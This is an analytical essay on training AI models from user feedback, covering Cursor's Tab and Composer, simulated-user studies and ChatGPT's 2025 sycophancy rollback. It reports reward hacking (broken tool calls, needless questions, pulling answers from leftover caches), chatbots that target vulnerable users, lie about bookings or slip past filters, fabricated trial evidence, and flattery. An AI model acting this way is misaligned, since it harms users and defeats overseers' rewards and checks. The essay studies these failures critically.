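Cursor sends each updated model to users and collects new records, whereas YouTube reused old records and corrected them with importance weights. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next update. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so each cycle covered roughly 25 to 33 million requests, although many would have led to no suggestion.

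This is practical because the reward usually arrives within seconds, when a programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion. YouTube's reward added up viewing over 4 to 10 hours.

Fresh data can also fill the gaps in the log where the old model showed nothing, but only if the current model still occasionally makes suggestions in those situations. If it has stopped making them altogether, there is no feedback to show that users would want one.

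The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), and most of the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

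Dropping 21 of every 100 suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, would by itself have raised the acceptance rate by 27%. No filter is that accurate, so Tab's remaining suggestions probably became better or easier to accept. Cursor does not report how long they were, which would help show which of these happened. The figures are Cursor's own, and its post gives no margins of error and mentions no randomised comparison.

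Acceptance also depends on the programmer. Cursor describes a study of tens of thousands of its users in which junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab and senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. The same suggestion may therefore receive a reward of 0.75 when one programmer accepts it and −0.25 when another rejects it. The difference may partly reflect how well the suggestion suits their work and partly how carefully they check it.

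### Composer and edits that persist

An agent's work is harder to score than a single suggestion, because a programmer may accept a large change and discover an hour later that it doesn't work. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures that Cursor uses for this. One, the "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. This rate falls when users rewrite the code or ask the agent to repair it, even if they accepted it at first.

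For the second measure, a language model judges from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz regard moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and pasting in an error report as a reliable sign of failure. Moving on is a less certain sign than they suggest, because users also move on when they have given up on a feature.

In 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how they train Composer on live use. Each cycle has four steps:

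1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turn the users' responses into rewards.
2. Update the model's weights.
3. Test the new version for regressions, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own coding sessions.
4. Release it to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the model being trained. The rewards are still noisy, and the team needs large batches to see any progress. They expect older data to make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

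Cursor uses training on live use to supplement a much larger amount of simulated training. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that imitate real sessions. Jackson and colleagues argue that such environments can reproduce the user's computer quite faithfully, but not the user. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes distinguish simulated environments from real ones and behave differently in them.

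The team compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test. With the new training, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the delay before a response (latency) fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a persistence rate of 80%, for example, would rise to about 82%. These figures also come from the company, which does not publish the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error.

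The cause of the improvements is also unclear. People may complain less because the agent is faster. Persistence can rise because the agent writes better code or because it attempts fewer difficult edits, and the published results do not include the number of edits. Composer did learn to avoid difficult edits at one point.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

To read a file or run a command, Composer sends the editor a structured instruction called a tool call. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those attempts never received a negative reward. Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

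A discarded example has no direct effect on training, but the behaviour in it can still become more common. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer completes a type of task 20% of the time. A proper attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6, so training makes proper attempts less likely. Probabilities must add up to one, so the alternatives become more likely, including the broken tool call that never appears in the data. On tasks that Composer completes 80% of the time, proper attempts average 0.6, so training makes them more likely and broken calls rarer.

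The team fixed this by including broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a proper attempt that earns −0.6 is better, even on the harder task.

In the other reward hack, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so asking a question let it avoid a penalty. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, even when Composer rarely edited anything. The share of responses with edits fell, and Jackson and colleagues write that it would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened.

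Tab's reward has a similar structure, since the model earns 0 for showing nothing and can therefore avoid a likely penalty. Showing nothing is desirable in a tool that makes unrequested suggestions, because the programmer just keeps typing, but doing nothing is a problem in an agent asked to do a job.

The team noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but does not say how. One option would be to give a penalty for each question. If the average reward for an edit with a chance of success $p$ were $p - 0.25$, as in the Tab example, and the penalty were 0.1, Composer would edit whenever $p$ was above 15%. But a fixed penalty would also discourage questions that users need.

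### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, including errors in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that reward hacking is also more likely to be caught, because real users want working code and will object if they don't get it, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

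That last statement is true, but it assumes the point in dispute. Both of Composer's reward hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users who got a broken tool call instead of a finished task were presumably dissatisfied, but Cursor had removed those examples from the data, so their reactions could not affect the reward. Monitoring revealed the unnecessary questions, and the post does not explain how the team discovered the broken calls. Neither case shows users' reactions correcting the model without the developers' help. Users of Meta's assistant also saw its misplaced goodbyes, but its rate of heart reactions still rose.

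Cursor has also used automated monitoring tools to catch reward hacking in simulations. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature, which specifies its inputs and outputs, from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface.

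Live training has an advantage here, because a real request for a new feature has no deleted answer for the model to find. Users can also reveal failures that no developer thought to test for. But they can only object to what they notice, so their feedback is much better for catching a broken tool call than a security hole in code that appears to work.

### Faults that appear weeks later

A function that miscalculates dates on 29 February may work correctly for years. The programmer accepts it, it stays in the codebase and nobody complains, so it scores well on every signal Cursor describes. Code can also stay because nobody has looked at it again, and programmers may delete good code because their plans changed.

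Studies of open-source projects give some idea of how often persistence misleads as a measure of code quality. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, discuss Xia and Miller's study of lines added to 182 repositories. Code from agents was changed or removed at about the same rate as human code, but its rate of defect-fixing changes was about 49% higher. Measuring persistence alone would therefore have shown no clear difference. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites another study in which developers merged follow-up fixes within 30 days more often for agents' contributions than for human ones, although only 3.68% of the agents' contributions needed one.

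The evidence is not settled. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result for defects depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. They also tested how other analytical choices affect estimates of persistence, using 854,139 lines from 215 repositories. Code from Devin, an agent that works largely unsupervised, appeared to last longer or less long than human code depending on how they tracked and counted lines. For agents that programmers supervise, including Cursor, the choices mostly changed the size of the difference, not its direction. Cursor does not explain whether its measure counts a line as lost when someone renames a variable or moves the line to another file, and a difference of 2.28% is small enough for such details to matter.

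*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) finds that open-source projects became more complex after adopting Cursor, which slowed later development. The study concerns the whole product, which also offers other companies' models, so it does not test the effects of Tab's or Composer's training. But harm spread across a codebase would be hard to detect with a reward for individual edits, because each edit may be acceptable by itself.

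Cursor could wait longer before calculating the reward, but that would conflict with its reason for releasing new versions so often. At one version every five hours, code judged after three weeks would come from a model about 100 versions old. Cursor would then need either the off-policy corrections it has tried to avoid or a reward model trained to predict the later outcome. Longer tasks will create the same problem even without a deliberate delay. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before a user responds. They expect that feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

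## Experiments with simulated users and audiences

In a simulation, researchers know the truth, so they can measure how often a model earns approval by misleading someone, without harming real users. Live data cannot show this, because users can only object to what they notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media readers. Both experiments used language models to simulate the people.

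### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues built four environments, with about 130,000 opening situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Environment | Situation | What earns high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encouragement to carry on |
| Booking-assistance | The chatbot tries to book a flight or hotel, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error |
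| Action-advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Getting the user to try it, because they then have a good experience |
| Political-questions | The user asks a question that reveals their politics | Agreement |

A language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. This was Llama-3-8B in three environments and GPT-4o-mini in action-advice, where Llama was not realistic enough. The chatbot itself started as a safety-trained Llama-3-8B, and each training cycle had three steps:

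1. Collect 160 conversations, each with a new opening.
2. Treat the ten with the highest ratings as if the user had given a thumbs-up, and the ten with the lowest as if the user had given a thumbs-down.
3. Make replies like the first ten more likely and replies like the last ten less likely.

For the third step, the team used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which, unlike DPO, needs only single replies labelled good or bad.

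GPT-4o-mini checked the conversations for harmful behaviour, such as lying about a booking or encouraging an addiction. In action-advice, the team also counted how often the simulated user took the harmful action. They tested the version with the highest reward, which a company would probably release.

When every user rewarded harmful replies, such replies appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice. In booking-assistance, the chatbot responded to failed bookings by claiming they had succeeded, carrying on as if nothing had happened, or questioning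 whether the user should travel at all.

The team also had one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training had not involved written reasoning. A developer who searched the reasoning for an intention to exploit people would rarely have found one.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

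Many people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues reran therapy-talk with a mixture of users. Some were exploitable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

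Suppose that exploitable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and caution 8. If 2% of users are exploitable, the average rating is 7.90 when the model cautions everyone and 2.14 when it encourages everyone. Encouraging only the exploitable users and cautioning the rest raises the average to 8.02, the highest possible. A developer watching the average rating would see a rise of just 0.12 points when the model switched from cautioning everyone to this strategy.

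The selection of conversations probably helped too. In a batch of 160, 2% is about three conversations. If all three received very high ratings, they would make up three of the ten positive examples.

The chatbot can target exploitable users only if it has a way to recognise them. With the ratings above, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. The word "gullible" in a profile is an unusually convenient hint, so the team tried other cues, with equal numbers of exploitable and other users. In one version, the only difference was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit them even faster. In another, the openings were identical, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal which users were exploitable. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable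 users and 20% of those with others. These follow-ups show that the cue can be arbitrary, but they don't show that such a weak cue would be enough when only 2% of users are exploitable.

### Safety tests and filters

Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer. Training often had little effect on the scores, even when every user was exploitable. When 2% of users in therapy-talk were exploitable, the scores were the same as before training. A quiz question contains none of the signs of vulnerability that the chatbot had learned to respond to.

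The team then mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data. This hardly reduced the harm in therapy-talk but improved the test scores, so a company that relied on those tests would have overestimated the chatbot's safety.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but it failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline cases that remained. In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking about the weather in New York. The filter missed many of these attempts, although its instructions explained that the user could not see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive.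 Users may never suspect this tactic, though they would eventually discover a false confirmation.

One version of the filter kept the harmful conversations as negative examples, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls. No version was clearly the best.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou had two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. The source material was real, and the models had to stay faithful to it. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers, who each chose between two versions, and the models learned to imitate the winning versions. With a second method, text feedback, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments.

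The table gives results for text feedback, which had a slightly higher win rate on average. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the original model. The other columns give the share of texts in which GPT-4o found each problem before and after training.

| Setting | Model | Win rate | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
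|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

"Disinformation" here means only that a text contains a number that is not in the source, so a false statement without a number would not count. For example, one trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

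The paper's abstract lists a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% rise is an increase from about 23 to 27 pitches in 1,024, and in two of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches, the rate was the same before and after training. The evidence that Llama became more deceptive in sales is therefore weak. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much clearer, because all three checks showed nearly the same large increase. However, repeated checks do not show whether a second training run would have the same result.

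El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Disinformation on social media rose by 9%, compared with 71% for the first audience. The claim that competition makes models less honest therefore holds for some measures and audiences but not others.

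### Later experiments

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) came closest to replicating the first study. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three of the four environments, and half of the users were exploitable. They used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same message, so a rare harmful reply has less influence than when training selects the best of 160 conversations.

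Some models again learned to exploit users, but the effect of model size depended on the environment. Larger models exploited people less in therapy-talk (a rank correlation of −0.84) and more in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72). In therapy-talk, the chatbot plays a therapist and is told explicitly how the user is vulnerable. When the researchers gradually made action-advice more like therapy-talk, larger models were no longer more exploitative than smaller ones. They concluded that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone.

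Safety training made a clear difference. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited therapy-talk users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. But of seven safety benchmarks, only one for sycophancy strongly predicted which models would become harmful, and only in action-advice. These results support Williams and colleagues' warning about standard tests, but their finding that harm emerges "reliably" now looks more dependent on the model and the set-up.

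*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also used KTO with simulated users and found that Qwen2.5-7B became substantially less honest when nearly 40% of them gave biased feedback. This share isn't directly comparable to the 2% in Williams and colleagues' study, which measured how a chatbot treated the exploitable users themselves rather than its honesty in general.

El and Zou did not test whether it was the false claims that won over their readers. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, come closer to testing this. Their models played a prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and earned rewards for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to identify. When the juror's belief started at 10%, a 4-billion-parameter model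 raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The model's fabrications increased from about one per trial to more than six.

Across 8,800 trials, misrepresentation, coercion and fabrication were among the tactics most strongly associated with a persuaded juror, after adjustment for the case and the set-up. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts, so models could earn the reward without dishonesty. Some fabrications were probably mistakes, because the models became worse at recognising false claims during training. Training them to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best compromise combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct.

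### How far simulated users can be trusted

Williams and colleagues designed their environments to reward bad behaviour. The booking tool always fails, and trying something harmful always leads to a good experience. The results therefore can't show how often a real product would develop this behaviour. The team accept this but say they wanted to show that it can emerge in plausible settings. They argue that some real users do reward flattery, judge advice by its immediate effects or fail to see what a chatbot has done, and that the 2% result means a small minority of such users is enough. They also cite a concurrent user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating them.

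The reply makes a persuasive case that harm is possible, but every simulated conversation received a rating, whereas perhaps 2% of real users rate anything. If 2% of users are exploitable and they give feedback as often as others, only four conversations in 10,000 would produce a rating from an exploitable user. That might be too few for a small company's model to learn from. A service with a million conversations would still collect 400 such ratings, although they would be less consistent than simulated ones.

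Language models are also imperfect substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39% of simulated users' messages contained polite phrases such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 20% of real users' messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers still tend to train assistants with role-playing models.

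It is hard to tell which way simulated users bias the results. An easily pleased simulated traveller may accept a false confirmation that a real one would question, but simulated users may also lack weaknesses that real people have. Eshuijs and colleagues compared the model that supplied their rewards with a second language model, and the two often gave different estimates of how satisfied a user would be.

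El and Zou also tested one model on 38 people, who chose between pairs of product descriptions. They preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated shoppers' 55.9%. The match is encouraging, although the significance test treats each participant's many answers as independent. The result also concerns only persuasion, because participants never received the products and so had no chance to discover false claims. In one of the study's examples, a trained model described a smartwatch case as silicone, although the product information did not mention silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish fabrications, which would weaken the incentive to deceive. Live cases such as ChatGPT's 2025 sycophancy update involve real users, but no experimenter knows which replies misled them.

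### Misleading users and changing what they want

Williams and colleagues distinguish feedback gaming from feedback tampering. In feedback gaming, the model exploits weaknesses in how a user gives feedback. For example, a chatbot may get a thumbs-up from a traveller by falsely confirming a booking. The traveller still wants a ticket, and the chatbot has changed only what the traveller believes. Feedback tampering changes the user more deeply, for example by altering their preferences, so that they give different feedback later.

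Suppose a man asks a chatbot every month how to spend his evenings. Today he would rate a suggestion to go running 7 and one to visit an online casino 6. After a month of gambling, he would rate the casino 9. A chatbot rewarded only for today's rating will suggest running. If its reward is the sum of this month's and next month's ratings, suggesting running twice earns 14 and suggesting the casino twice earns 15, so it will suggest the casino. The man's ratings are sincere throughout, and the chatbot does not have to tell him anything false.

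In general, if $r_u(y)$ is the rating that user $u$ gives to reply $y$, the reward over two months is

$$r_u(y_1) + r_{u'}(y_2),$$

where $u'$ is the same person after the first reply. Training on a single rating ignores the second term. A reward for return visits weeks later can include it, even if the developer only meant to reward useful answers.

Neither experiment tested for lasting changes of this kind. El and Zou's readers had fixed personalities, and Williams and colleagues' main conversations contained only one or two replies from the chatbot. Action-advice comes closest to such a test, because a user who tries smoking and enjoys it gives higher ratings afterwards. The team also tried conversations with up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harm was not significantly higher than in short conversations. They attribute this to the training method, and expect manipulation to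 become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

A company could catch some feedback gaming by asking for a second rating once the user knows the outcome. A traveller stranded at the airport, for example, would withdraw the thumbs-up. A second rating would not help in the gambler's case, because he would still approve. Someone would have to decide whether to count his earlier or his later wishes, and that choice is also the central difficulty in formal work on changing preferences.

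## ChatGPT's 2025 sycophancy update and its usage metrics

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. ChatGPT had about 500 million real users a week, unlike the chatbots in the simulations. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short, and the later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the tests in detail.

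According to OpenAI, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users. Fortune reported that when someone wrote that they felt like both a god and a prophet, the chatbot answered "That's incredibly powerful".

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are explicit feedback, but as with the hearts on Meta's assistant, a person can sincerely like an answer that does them no good.

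The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The post does not identify that signal or give any weights.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings have weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the totals are

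$$\text{honest: } 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.2w.$$

The honest answer wins as long as $w$ is below 0.4. If three separate changes each move 0.15 of the weight to users' ratings, the honest answer still wins after any one or two of them, but all three together bring $w$ to 0.45 and the flattering answer wins. Testing each change alone would not reveal this.

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a simpler explanation. Based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, it reports that the teams examining the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That agrees with OpenAI's first post, which blamed a focus on short-term feedback, but the second post says only that each change "may have played a part".

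The new reward probably does not fully explain the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but that version was among the "last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The March version's sycophancy must have had another source, possibly an earlier use of the same ratings, since the first post describes them as a normal part of training.

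### The tests before release

Engineers had built many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and compared these in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has publicly confirmed only the preference, writing that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The claim about return visits rests on unnamed sources, although OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

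Before each launch, OpenAI's experts also spend time talking to the new model. OpenAI writes that some of them thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. The Times, however, reports that according to three employees, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the employees are right, managers overruled staff who had correctly identified the problem, rather than just the vague unease that OpenAI describes.

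None of OpenAI's pre-release tests for HH measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called the launch the wrong decision.

### Choosing a version is also optimisation

Users' reactions influenced this update twice. Their ratings were used as a reward in training, which changed the model's parameters. Later, in the A/B test, their ratings and behaviour helped decide which finished version to ship. Choosing a version this way also optimises for what users reward, even if nobody trains a model on the test results, just as best-of-N sampling does when it selects among replies.

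Suppose a company tests five versions of a model and ships the one that people return to most. Suppose also that return visits and flattery both follow a bell curve across versions, with a correlation of 0.5. The best of five versions is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for return visits, so the shipped version will on average be about 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. If the company does this for five releases, and each new set of candidates varies in the same way around the last shipped version, flattery rises by about 2.9 standard deviations. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, though OpenAI's post does not describe how it chose the earlier ones.

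Selection is much weaker than training, because choosing among five versions uses far less information than training on millions of ratings. But a KL penalty that keeps each version close to its starting point does not stop drift from one release to the next. Selection can also favour a trait that came from a change unrelated to users' ratings, such as an improvement to memory.

A live test can expose a bad reward if it measures something the reward doesn't. OpenAI's A/B tests counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward was based on, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well. Return visits were a separate measure, but by employees' accounts they also favoured HH. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but HH would have passed that test too if satisfaction were judged by whether people come back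 the next day.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Goldman (2025) quotes the new wording, which told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI started restoring the March version, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, warned Goldman that telling a model not to flatter may only teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious".

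Test users liked the model, but the public quickly rejected it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the users who hated it were OpenAI's most vocal, so the average user may have kept liking it. People may also enjoy one enthusiastic answer about a business idea and discount the praise only after several more, or after seeing on social media that the chatbot thought a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

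An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. The Times identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine were admitted to hospital. HH was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases. We also cannot tell from a list of cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. However, the March version remained in use, and Altman had received the first strange emails from users that month.

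OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 people per version, that would be about 70 people per version. If a new version doubled the number to 140, average ratings and return visits would barely change. A direct count would show the increase clearly, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI writes that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, cites OpenAI's finding that 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work, so most use was personal in a looser sense.

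### Whether users favour flattery

The A/B test of HH is controlled evidence that people return more to a sycophantic model, but HH also differed from other versions in ways unrelated to flattery, so flattery may not be what brought people back. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports how much more people returned. A better experiment would randomly assign people to two versions that differ only in how much they flatter, follow both groups for several weeks, and ask them afterwards whether the advice was good.

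Events after August 2025 give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

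Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The number may be several times higher, because Fortune assumed 100 million daily users, while the Times refers to hundreds of millions. These users were the most attached to the old model, and they may have valued its warmth or its writing more than its tendency to agree with them.

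Frequent use is also weak evidence that a chatbot is good for people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were already lonely may have used the chatbot more.

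### Return visits and "user signals" after the rollback

Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and they remained one. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. Turley wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

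The article quotes no denial of this target, but OpenAI disputes what such figures mean. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful enough to do so. The target also does not specify how staff should reach it, and a faster or more accurate chatbot would attract people too.

On 1 December Altman went further and declared a "code red" in a memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the memo delayed other projects, including advertising, in favour of improving ChatGPT. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote Altman as asking in the memo for "better use of user signals". They take this to mean more training on one-click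 feedback from users, the kind that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. They also report that training on such feedback had significantly raised the number of daily users shown on OpenAI's internal dashboards, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects.

The quoted phrase is good evidence that Altman wanted to use such data more, but it is less clear how he wanted to use it. A developer could use thumbs-down ratings to find wrong answers without rewarding agreement, and Bloomberg's sources said that Altman did not specify exactly which fixes should have priority. There is clearer evidence of commercial pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarises another Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

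### What the companies say they optimise for

Two months before the Code Orange, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said publicly that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. The post also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and acknowledged that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

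In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI made the commitment "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that user trust would come before revenue. The commitment on time does not cover return visits, so a 5% target for daily users is compatible with it. It also does not cover thumbs-up ratings, which, as far as anyone has reported, played a larger part in the April update than time spent did.

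Advertising makes the choice of release criteria more important. OpenAI places advertisements below answers, so a version that keeps people asking questions creates more advertising space to sell. Even if advertisers had no influence on the answers, the company could end up releasing such a version if it considered revenue or the number of messages when choosing between versions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* raises the more direct concern of how users could trust a model trained to generate advertising revenue. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

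Most of the public evidence on how OpenAI keeps these promises comes from OpenAI itself. The company began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026 and had launched them in five more countries, including Britain and Japan, by August. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but did not define those metrics or publish any figures. In June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presented people's increasingly frequent use of ChatGPT as a sign of deepening adoption.

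After the April episode, OpenAI also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This is the more useful promise, because it allows OpenAI to overrule the live test on grounds other than users' immediate approval. Outsiders could check it if the company published the sycophancy scores of both the rejected and the shipped versions for each release.

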